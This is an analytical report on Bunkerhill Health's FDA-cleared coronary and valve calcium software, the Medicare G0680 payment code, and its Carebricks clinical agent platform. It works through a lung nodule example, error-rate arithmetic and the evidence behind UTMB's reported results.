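Bunkerhill had received eight more clearances by March 2026. The online directory *BunkerHill Health - FDA 510(k) Cleared Devices* lists these eight but not iCAC, probably because the company applied for that clearance under the name Bunkerhill, Inc.

| Cleared | Algorithm | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | iCAC | Coronary calcium on ordinary chest CTs without dye |
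| 27 September 2024 | CAC (gated) | Coronary calcium on gated heart CTs, in total and for each artery |
| 27 January 2025 | Bunkerhill AVC | Calcium on the aortic valve, on ordinary chest CTs without dye |
| 8 April 2025 | BunkerHill BMD | Bone mineral density |
| 1 July 2025 | Bunkerhill AAQ | The abdominal aorta, the main artery through the belly |
| 19 September 2025 | Bunkerhill ECG-EF | The heart's pumping strength (ejection fraction), from an electrocardiogram |
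| 3 October 2025 | Bunkerhill MAC | Calcium on the ring around the mitral valve, on ordinary chest CTs without dye |
| 6 March 2026 | Bunkerhill Contrast CAC | Coronary calcium on ordinary chest CTs with dye |
| 6 March 2026 | Bunkerhill Contrast AVC | Calcium on the aortic valve, on ordinary chest CTs with dye |

Calcium can stiffen and narrow the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart for the body. Bunkerhill AVC looks for this calcium, which the coronary software has to ignore. The company tested Bunkerhill AVC on scans from 33 American sites, according to the FDA papers reproduced in *Bunkerhill AVC*, a page in the database of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

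The main test was a Bland–Altman analysis, a standard way to compare two measurements of the same thing. The bias is the average difference between the software's score and the reference score across all scans. The limits of agreement are the range expected to contain about 95% of those differences. Bunkerhill AVC had a bias of −5.15 Agatston units and limits of −200.96 and 190.65. Its scores were about right on average, but any one patient's score could be off by about 200 units in either direction. That error is small for a valve that scores 3,000 but very large for one that scores 100.

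The software also draws a circle around the calcium it finds. About 83% of its circles were correct, and it found about 86% of the calcified areas. Bunkerhill based its pass marks partly on studies of how closely human readers agree when they outline calcium by hand, which suggests that the test compared the software's circles with hand-drawn outlines. If people drew those outlines on the same blurred scans that the software read, the test would have had the weakness that the Stanford team found in earlier studies.

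For the mitral valve algorithm, the limits of agreement were about twice as wide, from −399.57 to 386.64 units, according to Innolitics' *Bunkerhill MAC*. The gated algorithm did best, as one would expect with sharper images. Innolitics reports a weighted kappa of 0.972 on scans from six sites, against a pass mark of 0.90. Weighted kappa penalises a miss by three groups more than a miss by one, so the figure can't be compared directly with iCAC's 79.7%.

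The two algorithms cleared in March 2026 greatly increased the number of scans Bunkerhill could analyze, since doctors order many chest CTs with dye. Bunkerhill developed them with UCSF, Emory and MedStar and describes them as the first cleared for this use, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA clears Bunkerhill’s AI for chest CT*. Both report the volume of calcium in cubic millimetres instead of an Agatston score, presumably because the dye is bright and would distort a score that depends on density. The coronary result is harder to use in this form because the cholesterol guidelines give treatment thresholds in Agatston units, so a doctor can't simply look up what to do for a patient with 60 mm³ of coronary calcium.

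According to Innolitics' *Bunkerhill Contrast CAC*, the coronary version had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 92.9%. It apparently detected some calcium in nearly all patients who had it and rarely reported any in those who didn't. It was less reliable at marking the full extent of the calcium, with a recall of 75.5%. The page gives the bias as 25.41 mm³, but the limits of agreement, −249.13 and 198.32, are centred on −25.41, so the page is missing a minus sign. If the company subtracted the reference from the software's result, as is usual, the software tends to underestimate the amount of calcium.

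The company also compared the result on a scan with dye to the calcium on a scan without dye in 50 cases. The average difference was −4.36 mm³, with limits of about −77 and 68 mm³. A similar check of the aortic valve version in 65 cases found an average difference of 2.05 mm³, Innolitics reports.

Each clearance made the next one easier to apply for, because a cleared device can become a predicate. HealthCCSng was the predicate for iCAC, iCAC for Bunkerhill AVC, and Bunkerhill AVC for Bunkerhill Contrast AVC. Over those three steps, the devices went from analyzing the coronary arteries on scans without dye to analyzing a heart valve on scans with dye. At each step Bunkerhill argued that the change raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA accepted the device as equivalent. The rules allow this, and companies often do it. But a hospital learns little from equivalence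 alone, so it should look at the test results for the particular algorithm it plans to buy. The FDA took 45 days to review each of the contrast algorithms, compared with 111 to 249 days for the other six in the directory.

### Where a scan goes and who must look at the result

According to the FDA papers for Contrast AVC, which Innolitics reproduces, when a patient has a chest CT, the hospital's equipment automatically sends a copy to an on-site Bunkerhill computer called an Edge Server. For iCAC, the images come from the hospital's picture archive or from a router that forwards them.

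The Edge Server removes the patient's identity from the images and sends them to Bunkerhill's cloud server, where the algorithm runs. The Edge Server then receives the result, reattaches the identity, matches the result to the right scan and sends it to the physician's usual viewing software. The algorithm works in the background, and the original scan and report stay where they were.

This arrangement lets the company do its heavy computing outside the hospital without sending patients' names there. The algorithm can measure calcium from an image without a name, but to find out whether the patient already takes a statin, software has to identify the patient and open the health record. The agents therefore need much more access to patient data than the algorithms do.

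Under the FDA-cleared label, the results of all six calcium algorithms are "not intended to be used on a stand-alone basis". Any further action requires a recommendation from a physician who has reviewed the patient's results. The physician also decides whether the score appears in the patient's report. The picture of the calcium is for information only.

A hospital can still automate a lot under this label. Software could presumably sort the scores and prepare a referral for a doctor to approve. But the label doesn't allow a hospital to let software book a cardiology appointment on the score alone. The required reviews would take 450 hours if a doctor spent three minutes on each of the 9,000 patients in Khandwala's example.

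### The Medicare code

Clearance let Bunkerhill sell its algorithms, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, had no payment for this kind of search. In June 2025 Bunkerhill applied for one with help from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, Fierce Healthcare reports. It spent several months answering questions from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and used the NOTIFY-1 trial as part of its case.

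CMS created the billing code G0680, effective 1 April 2026. CMS's *April 2026 Update of the Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026) defines it as "algorithmic analysis" of a chest CT to detect and measure coronary calcium, aortic valve calcium or both, with a report. A hospital therefore seems to get one payment per scan even if it runs both algorithms. The definition does not include the mitral valve, bone density or the abdominal aorta.

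CMS pays for the analysis separately from the scan. It put G0680 in payment group 1492, one of its New Technology groups, which are price bands for services too new to have a reliable cost history. CMS normally pays the midpoint of the band, which for group 1492 ($11 to $20) is the $15.50 that Fierce Healthcare reports. Sean Bennett, Bunkerhill's vice president of operations, said the payment lets hospitals recover their costs "at the actual rate that they are incurring", but a flat payment can only approximate what any one hospital spends.

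CMS's *Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a notice for hospital billing staff, explains that a code and a price set how much Medicare pays if it covers a service, but don't guarantee coverage. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims decide whether to cover it, for instance by checking whether it is "reasonable and necessary to treat the patient's condition".

That test is hard to meet for an incidental finding. If a patient has a chest CT because of a cough, looking for coronary calcium does not help treat the cough. The software is most useful for patients who are not suspected of having heart disease, but hospitals may find claims for those patients the hardest to justify. Bennett said that the code is not "blanket approval" for broad screening and would reduce the financial risk for "a subset of patients". Jonathan Govette, who runs the lung screening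 startup Oatmeal Health, wrote that the code turns every chest CT for pneumonia, lung nodules or trauma into a test of heart risk, which overstates what Medicare will pay for.

The code is also part of a payment system for hospital outpatients, so it brings in nothing for inpatient scans, and private insurers decide for themselves whether to pay. Bunkerhill applied for the code, but competitors can use it too, including Nanox, whose device Bunkerhill had used as a predicate. Nanox's *Coding and Reimbursement Guide* points buyers of HealthCCSng to G0680 and advises them to check whether the patient's insurer covers the analysis.

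If Medicare paid for all 100,000 scans in Khandwala's example, the health system would collect $1.55 million a year, assuming it takes a year to do that many. That is about $172 for each of the 9,000 patients at risk. If Medicare paid for only 30% of the scans, the total would be $465,000, or about $52 per patient at risk. The hospital would have to use this money to pay for the software, the doctors' reviews and the calls to patients.

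Before April 2026, a hospital had to justify buying calcium software by the benefit to patients or by the income from later cardiology visits and procedures, which Fierce Healthcare describes as still unclear. Some hospitals were evidently willing, since the company had cardiovascular screening programmes at more than 10 health systems around the time the code arrived. With G0680, a hospital can set a known payment against the price of the software. If Bunkerhill charges less than $15.50 a scan, the payment for each covered scan is enough to cover its analysis, and a finance department can approve the purchase without relying on later income.

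The code's weakness is that Medicare pays for the measurement but not the follow-up. A hospital gets the same $15.50 whether a doctor calls the patient the next day or nobody opens the report. In NOTIFY-1, measurement alone did little for patients, yet a hospital has to find its own reasons to fund the follow-up.

The $15.50 rate may also change. Placement in a New Technology group is temporary, and CMS can later set a rate from hospitals' actual claims. In July 2026, CMS proposed leaving such software in its current groups through 2027 while it works out a better method, according to a summary by the American College of Radiology (ACR). *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief* (Muoio, 2026) reported that the final rule, issued in early November, raised outpatient rates in general by less than CMS had proposed. A hospital signing a contract of several years can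 reasonably use $15.50 in its first budget, but relying on that figure through the last year is risky.

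## The move to Carebricks: how a hospital agent is built and runs

A calcium algorithm gives a hospital a list of patients, but someone still has to call them. Carebricks is Bunkerhill's attempt to automate the calls, the referrals and much of the checking in between. Each agent combines general-purpose parts with the hospital's own instructions, so the same platform can rank patients for a kidney clinic or prepare paperwork for an insurer. Carebricks therefore has more uses than any single algorithm, but this flexibility also makes it much harder to test.

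### From single algorithms to a platform

Khandwala told Becker's Healthcare on its podcast that when he was a student, building a model for one use took three to six months. Large language models removed much of that work because they can answer questions about a text without separate training for each task. In This Week Health's *Executive Interview* (2025), he gave the example of a surgeon looking for candidates for weight-loss surgery. Software can now pass each patient's data to an off-the-shelf language model and ask whether the patient is a good candidate.

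Getting such a tool into daily use didn't become any easier. Felicis says IT reviews, connections to other systems, compliance approvals and a queue of other priorities stood in the way of the original calcium project at Stanford. A company that sells tools one at a time has to repeat all of this for each tool. Khandwala says separate prices add to the delay, because the hospital has to go back to its lawyers for every new use, which can take months. He would rather charge for AI the way a utility charges for electricity, by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a language model processes.

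A hospital that uses a platform does most of the connecting and contracting once, so its tenth agent should take much less effort than its first. Lin says UTMB has also replaced several vendors' tools with Carebricks. The case for a platform is convincing for a hospital with dozens of ideas for agents, but weaker for one that only wants to follow up lung nodules. Sharing parts also means that one fault can affect many agents. If Bunkerhill switched to a language model that was slightly worse at reading dates, every agent that relied on it could get worse on the same day.

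Bunkerhill Health changed its product's name from Careblocks to Carebricks between March and mid-September 2025, apparently without a launch announcement. In a press release of 4 March, Bunkerhill Health and Cleerly, a heart imaging company, used the old name and described a tool for following up findings on scans. Khandwala was using the new name by 17 September, when This Week Health published his interview. Six days later, Bunkerhill Health's *Bunkerhill Secures FDA Clearance for ECG-EF* (2025) used it for a platform that also handled prior authorization and registries. Some of the agents may be older than the name, since Bunkerhill Health said in January 2026 that UTMB had been deploying the platform "over the past year".

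### Who builds the agents

Bunkerhill Health calls Carebricks a "no-code" platform, meaning doctors and managers can build agents on it without programming. Khandwala's account to Becker's suggests that Bunkerhill's employees do much of the building. A senior executive at the hospital, such as the chief AI officer, decides whether an idea is worth pursuing and introduces Bunkerhill to the people who have the problem. Bunkerhill's staff watch them do the task by hand, or talk it through with them if nobody does it yet, and then reproduce it on the platform. The hospital doesn't need to supply any engineers.

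Claims about how long it takes to set up an agent range from "a couple of hours" in the 2025 interview, to "days" in the January 2026 release, to two to six weeks on the Becker's podcast. All three could be true if assembling an agent takes hours and agreeing on what it should do takes weeks. The estimate of two to six weeks is the best guide for a hospital because it covers the time from the first meeting to live use. That is still very short for testing software that affects patients, since a mistake that happens once in a thousand cases could easily not occur during a few weeks of trials.

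Khandwala hopes hospitals will also borrow agents from one another. That would save time, but a borrowed agent would need new tests because hospitals word their reports differently and send patients to different clinics.

### One nodule and the guideline for it

To illustrate the steps, suppose a 62-year-old former smoker goes to an emergency department with chest pain on 3 March 2026. A CT scan rules out a blood clot in the lungs. Near the end of the report, the radiologist mentions a solid 9 × 5 mm nodule (7 mm on average) in the upper part of the right lung. A nodule is a small round spot. Most are harmless, but a few are early cancers.

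American radiologists commonly follow the guideline that the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, published in 2017. For a single solid nodule, it advises:

| Size | Lower-risk patient | Higher-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up | Optional CT at 12 months |
| 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6 to 12 months, then consider another at 18 to 24 months | CT at 6 to 12 months and again at 18 to 24 months |
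| Over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, a PET/CT scan or a biopsy | The same |

The size is the average of the nodule's length and width, rounded to the nearest millimetre, so 9 × 5 mm counts as 7 mm. Smoking and a position in the upper lung both raise the risk. This patient should therefore have a CT between 3 September 2026 and 3 March 2027, and another between September 2027 and March 2028. The guideline doesn't apply to people under 35, people with a known cancer or a weakened immune system, or nodules found in lung cancer screening.

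### From the report to the next scan

Khandwala divides every agent into three kinds of part, or "bricks", which collect data, reason about it, and act on the result. Bunkerhill has described all three in general terms but has published little of the detail an outsider would need to judge how safely an agent works.

An agent needs a trigger to start it. At UTMB, according to VentureBeat's *Breaking the intellectual bottleneck*, the calcium software runs automatically on every completed CT scan, whatever the reason for the scan. An agent can also search old records. Khandwala gives the example of a doctor who wants to find past patients with fatty liver disease after the FDA approves the drug Wegovy for it.

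For the nodule, it makes sense for the agent to start when the radiologist signs the report. Bunkerhill hasn't published whether its agents wait for a signed report or reread it if the radiologist corrects it. An agent that read only a trainee's overnight draft could act on a measurement that a senior radiologist changed in the morning.

Besides the report, the agent needs the patient's age, smoking history, cancer history and earlier scans. Khandwala says Carebricks reads the structured fields and free text of the health record, along with published guidelines and the hospital's own rules. For some patients with a moderately narrowed aortic valve, for instance, Cleveland Clinic has its own pathway, which goes beyond the standard guidelines. *Bunkerhill Health Carebricks 2026* (Smith and Partridge, 2026), a case study of UTMB for the research firm KLAS, describes the record data as real-time.

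A feature called context control lets users choose which parts of the record the model reads, such as laboratory results, medications or imaging. An undated post on a Carebricks blog, where some other posts are still unfilled templates, says this makes answers faster and more relevant. An automatic mode chooses what to read, but Bunkerhill hasn't published how. Narrowing the sources can also cause errors. For example, if someone limits the nodule agent to imaging reports, it could miss a cancer diagnosis that appears only in a specialist's notes, and then apply a guideline that doesn't cover the patient.

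The reasoning brick contains a language model and a library of algorithms, many of them licensed from academic centres. Bunkerhill Health says UTMB's lung nodule agent finds nodules "on CT scans", but none of the company's nine cleared algorithms detects lung nodules. The agent presumably reads the radiologist's report, as the older Careblocks did. If so, it can't find a nodule that the radiologist overlooked or left out. The Next Web's *Bunkerhill raises $55M for hospital-built clinical AI agents* (2026) cautions that only some of the platform's algorithms are FDA-cleared.

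For this patient, the model should extract the size (7 mm), the texture (solid), the position and the scan date. Bunkerhill has not said which language models it uses for this. Khandwala named an OpenAI model in the 2025 interview, but only as an example of what a hospital could use. Without the model's name and version, a hospital can't tell whether a published accuracy study applies to its own agent.

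Once the facts are right, applying the guideline's criteria is simple arithmetic, which ordinary code does more reliably than a language model. VentureBeat reports that in UTMB's calcium programme, the imaging network calculates the score, and fixed rules then sort patients with scores of at least 100 into three risk tiers, using facts such as whether they take a statin or have ever seen a cardiologist. Bunkerhill hasn't published which of its other agents use fixed rules and which use a language model for this step.

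The rules are only as good as the facts they receive. Each of these misreadings would give the nodule patient the wrong plan:

| What the agent gets wrong | What it concludes | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the longer side, 9 mm, as the size | Over 8 mm | An unnecessary early scan or even a biopsy |
| Reads "previously 4 mm" as the current size | Under 6 mm | At most an optional scan at 12 months for a nodule that is growing |
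| Counts from 3 September, when it searched old reports, instead of 3 March | Scan due March to September 2027 | A scan up to six months late |
| Misses a 2023 scan showing the same nodule at 7 mm | New nodule | Repeat scans for a nodule that is probably harmless |
| Misses a 2024 scan showing the nodule at 4 mm | New nodule | Months of waiting when the growth needs prompt attention |

Confusing 4 mm with 7 mm is the most dangerous of these, because the agent would probably do nothing and nobody would get a message they could question. The earlier scans are a different problem. Their reports may be at another hospital, and reading more accurately wouldn't give the model access to them.

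According to Khandwala, an agent can act by texting the patient, sending a letter, notifying a doctor, creating a referral or other order in the health record, or filling in forms on insurers' and pharmacies' websites. He also wants to use newer models that can operate a program through its screen as a person would. This would let agents work in systems that have no direct connection to Carebricks, but they could also click on the wrong patient.

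The nodule agent might prepare an order for a CT in September 2026, message the patient's regular doctor and write a letter to the patient. Bunkerhill has not published a list of which actions need a clinician's signature, so the order might go out without one. Health record software can usually hold a draft order until a clinician signs it, and a mistake is much easier to catch in a draft than after the order has gone out. The patient may have no regular doctor, which is common enough in an emergency department that the hospital should decide in advance who gets the message.

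The FDA-cleared labels on the calcium algorithms require a physician to review the results before any further action, but those labels don't cover a nodule that a language model found in a report. The executive who approves a new agent judges whether the idea is worthwhile, not whether each patient's plan is right. A good check for the nodule would show the radiologist's sentence, the extracted size and date, and any earlier scans on one screen beside the proposed order. A nurse could then catch most of the errors listed in the table in under a minute, whereas a reviewer who saw only "CT due September 2026" would have little reason to object.

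Months later, the hospital may need to know why the patient did or didn't get a scan. A useful log would record which version of the report the agent read, the model and instructions it used, what it extracted, what it did, and who approved it. The agent also has to check in March 2027 whether the scan took place, since sending a message doesn't mean the patient was scanned. According to the Carebricks post, context control shows which sources the model relied on, which would cover part of the log. Bunkerhill hasn't published what else it records or how long it keeps the records.

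Stanford has been more open about its own system, ChatEHR, which connects language models to patients' records. Stanford HAI's *How to build a safe, secure medical AI platform* explains that Stanford routes every language model request through a single gateway, which it runs itself and uses to control access, keep logs and monitor the models. Bunkerhill may well have something similar, and its customers can presumably ask to see it.

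### How well language models do these tasks

The best published scores come from written test cases. *Evaluating AI performance in nephrology triage and subspecialty referrals* (Koirala, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 patient cases invented by two kidney specialists. The model had to decide whether each patient needed a kidney specialist and, if so, which kind. Across two runs, it was right about the need for a specialist in 99 to 100% of cases and about the kind of specialist in 96 to 99%.

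These are excellent results, and today's models are stronger than the one Koirala and colleagues tested. But even a perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, or about 300 wrong decisions in 10,000 referrals. The answers from the two rounds also matched only 97% of the time, so a few patients got a different answer although nothing about them had changed. A patient's place in the queue shouldn't depend on when the software ran, so a hospital would need to know whether its agent is also inconsistent.

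The test was also easier than a hospital's daily work. Whoever writes a test case includes the facts that matter, while a real referral may consist of one line and a record hundreds of pages long. UTMB's kidney agent also has a different task, which is to decide which patients who already have referrals should be seen first.

UTMB Health's *UTMB core innovation team codevelopment initiatives improve patient care and outcomes* (2026) illustrates this kind of ranking with two people waiting for a colonoscopy. One is a 45-year-old due for routine screening, and the other has abdominal pain and unusual bleeding. Any sensible method would put the second patient first. Ranking is harder when patients have similar symptoms and incomplete records, and specialists may disagree. A good test would have several specialists rank real referrals without seeing the agent's order, then measure how often the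 agent put a patient they considered urgent near the back.

Scores can differ widely from task to task. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* reports that 62 of 63 treatment plans a language model system produced from guidelines met all of the researchers' criteria. The researchers' medical coding system found only about 21% of the diagnosis codes on record for 958 hospital admissions. Coding is harder because there are thousands of possible codes and the people who assign them make some arbitrary choices, so the low figure can't be used to estimate how many nodules a nodule agent would miss. But a hospital that wants agents for both follow-up and billing can't assume that one will work well because the other does.

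JPS Health Network in Fort Worth, Texas, has studied a similar tool for lung nodules in live use. Its staff wrote a risk scale based on national guidelines and used language software to search for patients in the highest-risk group. Coordinators called navigators used the results to identify patients for referral to lung specialists. *Maximizing high-risk incidental pulmonary nodule referrals using artificial intelligence* compares detection and referral rates over 22 months, half of them before JPS began using the software.

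This design measures something that matters to patients, which a test on invented cases can't do. Its weakness is that other things, such as the number of scans or navigators, may have changed at the same time. A rise in referrals also doesn't show how many high-risk nodules the software missed. To find that out, someone has to read a sample of the reports it didn't flag.

There is even less evidence about agents that act inside a health record. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, built an assistant into a working record system and found that clinicians kept using it, mainly to find information and write documents. Clinicians read its answers before acting on them, so the study can't show how often an assistant would send a wrong order if allowed to.

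Griot et al. found that users sent less feedback in routine use than during the pilot. A hospital that counts complaints could conclude that its software was improving when people had just stopped reporting its errors. Griot et al. also recommend automated monitoring. Underreporting is likely to be worse with an agent that works in the background, because a doctor who never gets a message about a nodule has nothing to report.

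There is good evidence that language models can read a clear report and apply a clear guideline, but much weaker evidence that an agent can find the right facts in a real record, act on them correctly and keep doing so for months.

### What small error rates add up to

Some invented figures show what a hospital should expect. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 radiology reports, and 3% of them, or 300, describe something that needs follow-up. Sensitivity is the share of those 300 that the agent flags. Specificity is the share of the other 9,700 that it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%:

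- Found: 300 × 0.95 = 285
- Missed: 300 − 285 = 15
- False alarms: 9,700 × 0.03 = 291

Slightly more than half of the agent's 576 flags are wrong, although both accuracy figures look high. As with the calcium flags, this happens because real problems are rare. Here, reports without a real problem outnumber reports with one by more than 30 to 1.

A hospital can often adjust an agent to flag more reports or fewer. The table adds two other invented settings, with an assumed review time of three minutes per flag.

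| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed patients | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 90% | 3 | 970 | 23% | 63 hours |
| Middle | 95% | 97% | 15 | 291 | 49% | 29 hours |
| Selective | 90% | 99% | 30 | 97 | 74% | 18 hours |

Reading all 10,000 reports at the same speed would take 500 hours, so even the cautious setting saves most of the work. That setting may be a bad choice if reviewers see so many false alarms that they start to dismiss flags without reading them. The selective setting is easier on reviewers but misses ten times as many patients. Whether 15 missed patients is acceptable depends on how many the hospital misses now, which it should measure before it turns the agent on.

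Finding the report is also only the first thing that can go wrong. Suppose that the agent, in the middle setting, gets the size, date and earlier scans right for 97% of the patients it finds, and that 95% of its messages reach someone who acts on them. The number of patients who get the right follow-up is then:

300 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 263

About 37 patients don't get it, more than twice as many as the agent missed at the start, even though every step works at least 95% of the time. A human reviewer can recover some of the patients for whom the agent misread a size or date, but not the 15 the agent never flagged, because the reviewer never sees them.

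Those 15 are hard to find afterwards because they are among 9,424 unflagged reports, or about one in 630. A hospital that checked 100 of these reports at random would probably find no mistakes and could wrongly conclude that there were none. It would have to read about 1,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching the unflagged reports for words such as "nodule" or "follow-up" and having someone read those first would take less reading, but it would still miss a report that described the problem in other words.

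## 2025 to July 2026: what the agents did at UTMB and other health systems

UTMB checks for patients its software missed, at least for calcium. VentureBeat reports that radiologists there regularly take a random sample of the scans the software has scored, including those with low scores, and measure the calcium again without seeing the software's score. UTMB uses the sample to calculate the software's error, but it has not published the error rate or the figures behind its other reported results.

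### From one agent to 22

UTMB, in Galveston, Texas, handles more than a million patient visits a year. Its calcium programme began in late 2024. VentureBeat doesn't name the supplier, but Fierce Healthcare reports that UTMB works with Bunkerhill on calcium detection. In May 2025, UTMB's chief AI officer presented calcium detection as one of several projects, along with a chat assistant for 14,000 users (McCaffrey, 2025, *UTMB Health AI Innovation Show and Tell*).

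In January 2026 Bunkerhill Health counted more than 15 live agents at UTMB, with "dozens more in development". Garfinkle reported 22 live agents in July. UTMB added about seven in six months, which is steady but slow for a platform that is supposed to turn ideas into live agents in days. Many of the dozens in development were probably still waiting for approval or testing, or had been dropped.

Neither the company nor the hospital has published a full list of the 22. The two press releases, Fierce Healthcare and the KLAS case study together name these kinds of work:

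- finding calcium in the heart's arteries and referring patients to cardiology
- finding aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery) and arranging follow-up
- following up lung nodules and other incidental findings
- ranking referrals in specialties with long queues
- checking whether patients are ready for surgery
- interpreting laboratory and imaging results
- preparing prior authorization requests
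- improving the documentation and billing codes for hospital stays

UTMB Health describes similar referral ranking in nephrology, endocrinology, infectious disease and rheumatology. A hospital could count that as one agent or four, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do.

Bunkerhill and UTMB have announced results for four of these jobs: heart disease, kidney referrals, lung nodules and billing. They published no baseline, comparison group or error count for any of them. The only patient count they gave is a single triple bypass case. UTMB's staff don't appear to have published a paper or conference abstract on any of the four.

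### The triple bypass

In the best-known case, according to Bunkerhill Health, the calcium agent flagged a man in its first month as being at imminent risk of a heart attack. Cardiologists confirmed the risk, and surgeons performed a triple bypass, an operation that routes blood around three blocked arteries. The company says his care team credits the early detection with saving his life.

UTMB has published two accounts of heart patients whose disease was found this way, and neither mentions a triple bypass. UTMB's *New AI-driven early detection tool leads to diagnosis of cardiac disease* (2026) describes an unnamed man who had gradually been losing the ability to do everyday things. After the software detected calcium on an ordinary CT scan, doctors found that he had heart symptoms and ordered a dedicated heart CT, a stress test and finally an angiogram, an examination of the arteries through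 a thin tube. The angiogram showed severe disease in several arteries, and he had surgery.

The other patient is David Hirsch, a police officer. According to UTMB (2026), he received an unexpected letter saying that an AI program had analyzed CT scans of his lungs and that he should see a cardiologist. Doctors found a blockage in the artery nicknamed the widow-maker before it had damaged his heart muscle. He had a procedure to restore blood flow and recovered well. Texas Monthly produced this story as sponsored content for UTMB.

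These could be two patients or one, and either could be the man in the press release. The company mentioned "open-heart surgeries" in its January release, so there were presumably at least two operations.

Hirsch's case shows that the whole process can work. The software found the calcium, Hirsch received the letter and made the appointment, and the doctors found a serious blockage. Without the software, the scan might well have stayed in the archive, as Khandwala's father's did. Hirsch's cardiologist, Hani Jneid, said that the diagnosis "would have been missed for some time" and that Hirsch could have had a heart attack or died suddenly. That claim is reasonable, but saying that the software saved his life would go too far, since nobody knows when or whether he would have had a heart attack.

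A calcium score also can't show "imminent risk", since many people with high scores never have a heart attack. Doctors need further tests to find out whether a blockage is dangerous. If the man in UTMB's February account is the triple bypass patient, he had symptoms that could have led to a diagnosis without the software, though perhaps much later.

More importantly, UTMB hasn't published what happened to the other high-risk patients. McCaffrey told VentureBeat that the programme evaluated about 450 scans a month and identified five to ten high-risk cases. At that pace, it would have evaluated about 8,100 scans in its first 18 months and found 90 to 180 high-risk patients. The public knows what happened to perhaps two or three of them. Others may have started a statin, had stress tests that found nothing, or never answered the letter. A hospital deciding whether to copy the programme needs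 to know how many patients had each outcome, and how many had invasive tests they turned out not to need.

UTMB gave Fierce Healthcare one broader figure. In early results, 11.7% of patients having routine chest CTs had significant calcium that wasn't being treated. The figure is believable because it is close to the 9% in Khandwala's example of a large health system, but UTMB didn't say how many patients it was based on. It measures how often the software finds something to follow up, not how often patients benefit.

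At 450 scans a month, 11.7% would be about 53 patients, far more than the five to ten McCaffrey described. Both figures can be right, because UTMB sorts patients into three risk tiers and the five to ten may be only those in the highest. Patients who score at least 100 and have no record of treatment or a cardiologist visit get a digital message, and their regular doctor gets a note. Those who score 300 or more also get a phone call. A person has to confirm the score and risk tier before any message goes out. At three minutes each, reviewing 53 patients would take less than three hours a month, so the programme is small enough for people to check properly.

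VentureBeat says the software runs on every CT scan at UTMB, but 450 scans a month seems far too few for a health system of its size. The 450 are more likely the scans that iCAC was cleared to read, which are chest CTs without dye in patients aged 30 and over. Bunkerhill has also had clearance for scans with dye since March 2026. If UTMB adds those, it will have many more findings to confirm and patients to call and treat.

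### Shorter waits for a kidney specialist

Bunkerhill Health says the nephrology agent cut average waits by more than 50%. HLTH (2026) attributes this figure to UTMB, but in the press release the company makes the claim itself. UTMB Health's article on the triage tools describes the same kind of sorting but gives no waiting times.

An average can fall by half without anyone getting into the clinic sooner. Suppose 100 patients each wait 60 days for a kidney specialist. The hospital then moves 60 of the less urgent patients to a remote consultation within five days. The specialists do these consultations in the time they save on clinic visits, so the other 40 patients still wait 60 days. The new average is:

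(60 × 5 + 40 × 60) ÷ 100 = 27 days

That is a fall of 55%, but the 40 patients who need to be examined in person are no better off.

The agent is also supposed to put the sickest patients first. If 10 of the 40 clinic patients are urgent and the agent gets them in after 10 days, the other 30 have to wait longer, about 77 days, because the clinic has no more appointments than before. The table compares the two cases using the same invented numbers.

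| Patients | Before | Remote consultations only | Remote consultations and urgent patients first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 suited to a remote consultation | 60 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 10 urgent | 60 days | 60 days | 10 days |
| 30 other clinic patients | 60 days | 60 days | 77 days |
| Average of all 100 | 60 days | 27 days | 27 days |

The average wait is 27 days in both cases, although urgent patients wait 60 days in one and 10 in the other. When appointments are all about the same length, changing the order of a queue doesn't change its average wait, because each patient who moves up pushes others down. So ranking patients by severity, the part of the job that needs AI, can't explain why UTMB's average fell. The ranking may still be the agent's greatest benefit. McCaffrey told Fierce Healthcare that the aim was to work out "who has a finding that really can't wait". Comparing the average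 wait for urgent patients before and after the agent was introduced would test whether the ranking helped them.

Remote care is one likely reason the average fell. UTMB Health says its own staff used the standard tools in Epic, the health record software, to build an e-consult system for less urgent referrals. In an e-consult, a family doctor gets a specialist's advice by message, and the patient doesn't need a separate appointment. If the hospital counts an e-consult as the end of a patient's wait, some of the improvement may be due to this system rather than to Carebricks.

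With the invented waits above, remote consultations alone would have to handle about 55% of referrals to halve the average wait. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a pilot in 2016 and 2017 in which e-consults made up 32.2% of nephrology referrals from four clinics. At that share, the average wait would fall only to about 42 days. UTMB may have moved a larger share of its patients to remote consultations than Duke did, but other changes could also have shortened the wait.

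One of those changes was hiring. UTMB's *Faculty Group Practice Newsletter* (2025) describes two recent hires in nephrology, one leading a weight management programme for patients who must lose weight before surgery and the other specializing in older patients. More doctors normally means shorter waits. But the newsletter also says that referrals were growing, which would lengthen waits, and UTMB's *Faculty Group Practice Newsletter* (2026) shows the kidney specialists taking consultations for inpatients at another campus. If UTMB halved its waits while demand was rising, that would be a better result than the percentage alone suggests.

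UTMB's leaders treat the software as part of a broader operational change. In a 2026 podcast episode, *Using AI and Operational Strategy to Transform Care Delivery*, Salim Hayek, who chairs internal medicine at UTMB, discussed AI referral triage together with "operational redesign". Combining the two is probably sensible for a clinic, but it makes the agent's contribution very hard to isolate.

The average wait also depends on which patients are counted. UCSF's *Optimizing New Patient Self-Scheduling Pathways with AI/ML* (2025), a proposal for a different company's referral tool, says that about half of referrals are never completed. If a clinic counts only the patients it eventually sees, its average leaves out those who give up after three months. An agent that kept these patients from dropping out could raise the average, because their long waits would then be counted.

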